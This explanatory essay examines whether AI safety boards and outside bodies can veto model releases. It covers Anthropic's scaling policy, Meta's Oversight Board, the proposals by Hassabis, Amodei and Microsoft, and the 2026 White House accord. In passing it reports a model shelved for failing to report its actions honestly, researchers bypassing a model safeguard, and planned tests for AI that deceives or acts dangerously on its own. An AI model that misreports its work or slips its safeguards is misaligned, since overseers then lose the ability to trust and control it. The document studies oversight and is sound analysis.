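Version 3.0 also gave Anthropic's directors and trustees something close to a release veto in one situation. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve models and the company's published risk reports by themselves. But if they want to go ahead largely because competitors' models already create similar dangers, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. This power is much more direct than choosing directors, and it applies when competitors are putting the most pressure on the company.

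Anthropic's approval requirement has some weaknesses. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so presumably decides whether the argument about competitors played a big enough part to require approval. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, not with each release. The directors can also change the policy without the trustees' consent, after consulting them. But since April 2026 the trustees have been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and reject the reviewers Anthropic proposes, which should help them notice a weak argument.

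In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Thezvi counts these approvals among the few commitments in the new policy that matter, but warns that Anthropic can change the contents at any time. He also complains that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In an earlier post on the same policy, though, he gave it credit for breaking them openly.

Lost trust is part of K, so Anthropic's fundraising after it broke its safety promise is rough evidence of how much a company loses by doing so. Nine months later, it raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing and another $26 billion privately. It may have lost some recruits or customers over the broken promise, but its investors don't seem to have minded much.

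A sincere belief that winning is important can also make a delay look worse. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list in which the critic Nathan Calvin accuses Anthropic of commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". Managers who believe this will think that waiting harms safety, by losing them their lead, as well as revenue. They can then tell the board that releasing the model is the safer choice, and the board can't answer them just by pointing out that they also stand to get rich.

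### The argument that safety pays

So far we have assumed that safety costs money. There is a good case that unsafe releases often cost more, because customers, employees, insurers and investors all have reasons to punish a company for them. If so, L is large, and managers will usually choose the delay a safety board would have wanted.

Customers are the most obvious example. A bank that lets an AI agent into its systems needs to know that the agent will follow instructions and report honestly what it has done. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults in these areas.

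Employees may matter even more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down, and claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He has noticed a similar effect with customers and the media, and calls the result a "Race to the Top". This account flatters Anthropic, but it is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers.

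Insurers could give developers a financial reason to invest in safety before anything goes wrong. A company that insures businesses against hacking might refuse to cover a developer that skipped safety reviews, or charge it more, so that it pays for some of the risk in advance. It is unclear how far insurers already do this with the leading AI companies.

Investors have a lot to lose from an accident. In the invented example, managers would choose the one-month delay themselves if the company's share of the harm came to more than about $83 billion. Anthropic is now worth more than $1 trillion, so its shareholders would lose that much if its share price fell by little more than 8%.

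There is also some evidence that the argument has worked. Anthropic built better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons because its policy required them, and it found the burden reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first.

### Where the argument runs out

A filter against weapons questions costs a company much less than a delay, because the filter inconveniences a few biologists while a delay postpones all sales of the new model. Anthropic doubts that the more demanding safeguards will be affordable, and Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases", though that may be worth it.

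The argument about share prices also gets weaker as a company's revenue grows. If the model in the example brought in $60 billion a year, another invented figure, a month's delay would cost $5 billion. The company's share of the harm would then have to exceed $500 billion, half the value of a company worth about $1 trillion, before managers chose to wait.

Investors also notice a delay immediately, whereas the accident it is meant to prevent might never have happened anyway. A manager who launches a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster will seem to have made the right choice 99 times out of 100. Legal experts told NPR that stock market pressure may cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost each of its founders at least $200 million.

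The most important problem is that developers lose business much more reliably when they harm customers than when they harm strangers. If an AI agent deletes a bank's records, the bank will stop paying for it. If a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital, the criminal has no reason to stop paying, and the hospital may never have been a customer. Lawsuits and bad publicity shift some of the cost of such attacks to the developer, but probably not most of it. The commercial argument for safety is therefore strong for unreliable products but weak for the catastrophes that safety boards are mainly supposed to prevent.

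### Why a profitable delay says little about a board

When managers delay a model because an accident would be bad for business, the public is just as safe as if a board had forced them. But the delay is weak evidence that a board can override the profit motive, because the managers would have done the same without one. In the one-week row of the table, they choose to wait whether K is zero or $10 billion.

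Most of the 2026 delays are hard to interpret for this reason. A company with no safety board might well have held back GPT-6.1 Astra too.

Some safety decisions seem to have cost Anthropic real money. Amodei's examples include delaying Claude Mythos, filtering biological questions very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Thezvi agrees that choices like these were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced several of them, and Amodei concedes that people could suggest ulterior motives for each. Even if every one was a pure sacrifice, they would show only that Anthropic's managers sometimes put safety ahead of revenue, not what the trustees could do about managers who put revenue first.

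When K is zero, a board can still change the outcome by changing what managers believe. Suppose the members ask for another month of testing data, and the data show that the chance of harm is 5%, not 1%. Releasing the model would now cost the company $1 billion on average, more than the $0.83 billion it would lose by waiting, so managers should agree to the delay without argument. Something like this may explain why OpenAI's committee got its two delays without pushback.

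This kind of influence is valuable, and even a purely advisory board can have it, but only when managers have underestimated the danger to their own company. If they already accept the board's 1% estimate and still prefer to launch, more evidence won't help, and the board needs a veto that the company can't ignore without serious consequences.

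## Proposals for boards whose veto would hold

Managers are more likely to obey a safety board if ignoring it would have serious consequences for them. A company can arrange this by giving its board better rules and more independence. Otherwise, a government, or the industry acting together, can give the decision to someone the company doesn't control.

### Designing a stronger board

Schuett and colleagues break the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision rules and resources. They don't recommend a single design, but some of their options would protect a release veto much better than others.

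The board's responsibilities should include reviewing releases, which is only one of the six jobs that Schuett and colleagues list. A board could instead spend its time advising the directors, assessing risks, checking the company's risk management or interpreting its ethical principles. The sixth job, hearing from whistleblowers, would help a veto because an engineer who has found a flaw that management wants to ignore could take it straight to the people able to stop the release. But Schuett and colleagues warn that handling whistleblowers badly could easily make things worse, and that other teams may assess risks less carefully if they expect the board to do it.

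A veto is legally safer with an outside board, because a company can sign a contract that makes the board's decisions binding. One outside board could also serve several companies, sharing the cost among them and learning from each. But few companies would agree to an outside board, because they couldn't control the result. Outsiders also take longer to learn how a company works, though some could sit in on its research meetings to catch up.

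The members should choose their own successors, and removing one should take a special majority and a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct. Schuett and colleagues think nobody should be able to remove a member over the substance of a decision. With this protection, a company that picks the wrong people at the start may be unable to remove them. Members would ideally work full-time so that they understand the models and the company better. None of the outside boards in the 2023 paper seemed to require this, and full-time experts are expensive and hard to find.

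A board's voting rule can decide whether its veto works. Suppose a model is released unless four of the board's five members vote to stop it. Two members who are unsure, or who miss the meeting, are enough to let the release go ahead. If the release instead needs four votes in favour, the same two members are enough to block it. The second rule is much better for a veto, but under it an undecided board will block harmless models too.

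A board also needs to be able to call its own meetings. If it can meet only when the company asks, it can't respond to an emergency.

The contract might let the company's directors overrule the safety board if they do so by at least as large a share of the vote. If the board voted four to one against a release, six of a company's seven directors would have to vote to overrule it. The company could then overrule a foolish veto, but its directors would have to take responsibility for doing so. This offers little protection at a company whose chief executive picked the directors.

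Finally, the board needs money that the company can't take back, and enough of it to hire its own experts. Otherwise the members must rely on management's test results, as seems to be the case for OpenAI's committee. One drawback is that the board may pay for tests the company has already run.

### What Meta's Oversight Board can and can't do

People who want a strong AI safety board often point to Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 after several crises. It reviews the company's decisions about what users may post on Facebook and Instagram.

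Meta funds the Oversight Board several years in advance through a trust. The trust pays a separate company, which contracts with the members, so Meta can't easily punish the members by cutting their budget after a decision it dislikes. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice, and a committee of members proposes new ones. But Meta appoints the trustees, who formally appoint the members, so the arrangement isn't completely independent of Meta. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues put the Oversight Board's annual budget at $20 million. A model that earned $10 billion a year would bring in that much in less than a day, so the leading AI developers could easily afford a similar board.

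Meta has to comply when the Oversight Board orders it to restore or remove a post. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta may reject as long as it responds publicly. The board has no binding power over product launches, including releases of Meta's Muse models.

By July 2026 the Oversight Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to Yoshino and Lemos. By the Board's own count, Meta had adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations "either whole or in part", though adopting part of a recommendation may change little.

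The main criticism of this record as a precedent for AI is that the binding decisions cost Meta almost nothing. A company can restore a post without losing noticeable revenue, so Meta's compliance doesn't show that it would obey an order to shelve a product. The same criticism applies to the corporate ethics committees that turned away single customers.

The Oversight Board has also decided only two or three cases a month, on platforms with billions of users. This pace matters less for AI, because a developer releases only a few flagship models a year and a board could review all of them. But the board would have to review them before release. Unlike Meta, which can restore a post it wrongly removed, a developer can't get back a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once it has published them.

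### Lessons from its members

Yoshino and Lemos think AI companies should set up independent bodies that make specific decisions and publish their reasons. They think members should come from around the world and serve fixed, staggered terms, and that the company should be able to remove them only for cause. They admit that the Oversight Board, on which they both sit, is "far from perfect".

They also want the body to have a duty to act. OpenAI's agreement with California doesn't impose one on the company's safety committee. A duty to act could still be hard to enforce, since members can always claim they looked at the evidence and weren't worried.

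Another of their lessons is that a board should apply standards the company can't change whenever they become inconvenient. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The Oversight Board relies partly on international human rights law, which Meta can't rewrite. But human rights law doesn't specify how often a model can help a hacker before it is too dangerous to release. An AI board would need technical thresholds controlled by someone other than the company.

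Publishing the board's reasons would help too, because managers find it harder to ignore an objection that their employees and customers have read. Some reasons would be dangerous to publish in full, such as a detailed explanation of how a model breaks into hospital computers. In those cases, the board could publish its decision immediately and withhold the details until the company has fixed the problem.

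Nossel (2026), another member of the Oversight Board, also draws on her experience there in *Tying Tech to the Mast* to assess what effective AI oversight would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The image suits a release veto, which a company has to accept before it knows how much money a particular model will make. Yoshino and Lemos report that Nossel has also criticised Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a set of principles for the model's behaviour, for having no enforcement mechanism and not recognising the rights of Claude's users.

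### Moving the decision outside the company

In 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the president of Microsoft each proposed giving outsiders more power over AI. Their plans differ mainly in who could refuse a release and what would happen to a company that ignored the refusal.

| Proposal | Who could say no | What would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, first stage (July) | Nobody, though an industry-funded standards body would review models | Reputation |
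| Demis Hassabis, later stage | The standards body | Loss of access to the US market |
| Dario Amodei (June) | A federal agency | A law allowing the government to block or reverse a release |
| Microsoft (October) | Independent evaluators, in situations still to be decided | Laws, with the penalties unspecified |

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis modelled his proposal on Finra, the private organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. AI developers would pay for a similar body and share their most advanced models with it up to 30 days before release. It would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether they deceive people or act dangerously on their own.

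At first, companies would take part voluntarily. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Only the later stage would therefore include a release veto.

TechCentral reported that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day. Their support is encouraging, but companies can easily support a review that can't stop a release. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, objected that under a voluntary system "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He pointed out that international standards bodies in banking and finance worked because countries faced real penalties for ignoring them.

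Hassabis would give most of the seats to independent technical experts, which addresses a common objection that outside boards don't know enough. Other seats would go to industry, government and the open-source community. The body would also work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on tests related to national security.

That would probably give the board enough expertise, but the experts might not be very independent. Many of the people who best understand these models work, or used to work, for the companies that make them. Paul Christiano, for example, has had roles at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A board that turned away everyone with such a background would lose a lot of knowledge.

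The industry might also capture the body, since it would be paying for it. Hassabis wants to exempt start-ups and academic researchers. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, this sidesteps the accusation that large companies are using regulation to hold back small ones. That seems right, but the exemption would not stop the body from going easy on the large companies that fund it.

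A month's review could delay useful models, though part of it could overlap with the developer's own tests. The US government has already pushed companies to submit models a month before release. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it was slowing the model down, and the company withstood the wait. But even a short delay does some harm when a model helps doctors or people who repair software. A month is also too short to settle the hardest questions, such as whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon.

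The best argument for a board shared by competing companies is that each company would lose less by waiting, because the others would have to pass the same test and wait for their results too. Managers would then find even a fairly cautious veto easier to accept.

The system would work less well if some competitors stayed outside it. Hassabis wants the rules to cover models from every country, but he hasn't explained how an American body would get Chinese developers to cooperate. It could presumably keep their products off the US market, but people could still download open models. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, released its latest model as open source.

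### Amodei's federal agency

Amodei wants the veto to belong to the government from the start. In an essay published on June 10, 2026, he called for compulsory testing and auditing of the most advanced models. He wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fails, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe plane. Turan (2026) quotes him as saying it was "time to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation".

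A federal agency's power to stop a release is the strongest veto anyone in the industry has proposed. Managers could fire a troublesome board member or change their company's policy, but they couldn't fire an agency's officials or change its rules. An agency could also order a company to withdraw a model after release, which would help when a danger is discovered late.

Two days after the essay appeared, Anthropic shut down its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to the government's export control order. The order came after researchers at Amazon bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said they had only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and argued that less capable models from its competitors could do the same. Restoring access took two weeks of negotiation, and the company complained that there were no rules or set procedure for it.

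The government could already stop a model. Amodei's proposal would add tests that the company knew about in advance, making a refusal easier to predict and challenge. Neither his proposal nor Hassabis's would necessarily remove the government's existing power. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that export controls had become "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company they found inconvenient. Relying on a government veto requires trusting the people who run the government, and how trustworthy they are will vary.

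Amodei has asked for an agency that could have withdrawn his best-selling product, which would be a strange request if he cared only about money. He may well benefit, though, if regulation makes it harder to catch up with Anthropic, and critics of the industry suspect that executives who call for regulation want rules that will preserve their companies' lead.

The more serious problem is how long legislation could take. Amodei himself wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI may have advanced enormously by then. The White House wasn't keen on the idea either. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, said "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines.

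### Microsoft's brakes and evaluators

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made his proposals in October, in a BBC interview and at a briefing before an international AI summit in Dublin. He complained that a carton of milk faces more safety rules than AI, according to Geo News' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026).

Smith wanted independent evaluators, chosen by public authorities, to check new AI products. Știrile ProTV's *Șeful Microsoft, declarație surprinzătoare despre IA* reports, in Romanian, that he also thought governments should decide when a product needs these experts' approval before its launch. That would give the evaluators a veto over those releases, but Smith didn't specify which products would need approval, and a flagship model sold for general use might not be one of them.

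Much of Smith's plan deals with what happens after a release. Companies would have a legal duty to tell the victims when an AI agent broke into their systems. Customers would also get "safety brakes" that let them slow down or switch off an agent themselves. In ECO's *Presidente da Microsoft quer leis para manter IA sob controlo humano* (2026), Smith compared these to the circuit breaker in a house, saying he doesn't want to have to ring the electricity company to cut the power if there is a risk of fire in the kitchen.

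A brake can't replace a release veto, because the customer has to notice the problem in time and a criminal who is deliberately misusing the model won't use the brake. A brake might still help in cases that a release veto misses, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

Smith's ideas also suit Microsoft, which sells software for monitoring and controlling AI agents. That doesn't make them bad ideas.

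In September, Smith had also given the best recent evidence that the Deployment Safety Board still exists. Bloomberg's *Microsoft President Backs Deployment of AI Safety Evaluators* (2026) reports him saying that Microsoft took part in safety discussions with OpenAI through a board, staffed by both companies, that helps determine when models are safe to release. His statement makes it much more likely that the joint board survived the renegotiation of the companies' partnership, but it doesn't establish whether the board can refuse a release, because helping to determine when a model is safe could just mean giving advice. Smith evidently doesn't think such arrangements are enough, since he told reporters in Dublin the next month that AI companies couldn't limit themselves to self-regulation.

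### What companies had adopted by December 2026

The main agreement companies have made, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is much weaker than any of these plans. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

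The one-page accord asks each company to do four things:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too
- appoint an independent committee of its directors to oversee all this and make sure that somebody fixes any problems

The committee sounds a little like OpenAI's, and it might give companies such as Nvidia oversight they didn't have before. But its job is to oversee the controls, and published accounts of the accord don't mention any power to stop a release. A determined committee could argue that a problem isn't fixed until the company holds the model back, but management could disagree, and the accord wouldn't settle the argument. The committee would be especially weak at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

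The audits have similar limits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing models. Each company can therefore presumably choose its own auditor, who will know that a harsh report could lose them next year's contract.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. A company that broke it would get some bad publicity and perhaps anger the president. The president's anger might worry executives more than a fine would, though that depends on whether the president cares about AI safety at the time. The signatories left open the possibility that the accord's terms would later become law.

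There has been some progress since then. The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On December 3 officials and the companies agreed on the first deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
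|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any minimum standards to check against. The deadlines are still useful, because outsiders will be able to see whether the companies have met at least some of them. In early December, none of the deadlines had passed.

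Hassabis wanted his standards body to start work by the end of 2026, but it is unclear whether it will. The safety group that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning may have grown out of his idea. However, it would operate without government oversight, so it would lack the part of his plan that could eventually have kept an unsafe model off the market. Congress does not appear to have created anything like Amodei's agency.

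In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work alongside the staff could learn about a problem long before a committee of part-time directors would. At OpenAI, for instance, they might have objected to the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

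How much this helps will depend on whom the evaluators can report to. Management can ignore evaluators who report only to it. If they can report directly to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, they would give it the independent technical help it seems to lack, and the committee already has the power to act on their findings. The companies would also have to let the evaluators publish, or at least make it embarrassing to remove them.

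Illinois's audit requirement for AI developers, which starts in 2028, goes further than the accord in one respect. It is a law, so a company can't drop it just because a competitor has released something better. But an audit can only reveal that a model or a company's safeguards are unsafe, and someone else still has to stop the release. If developers keep releasing models at the 2026 pace, they will have released several more generations before the first audit is due.
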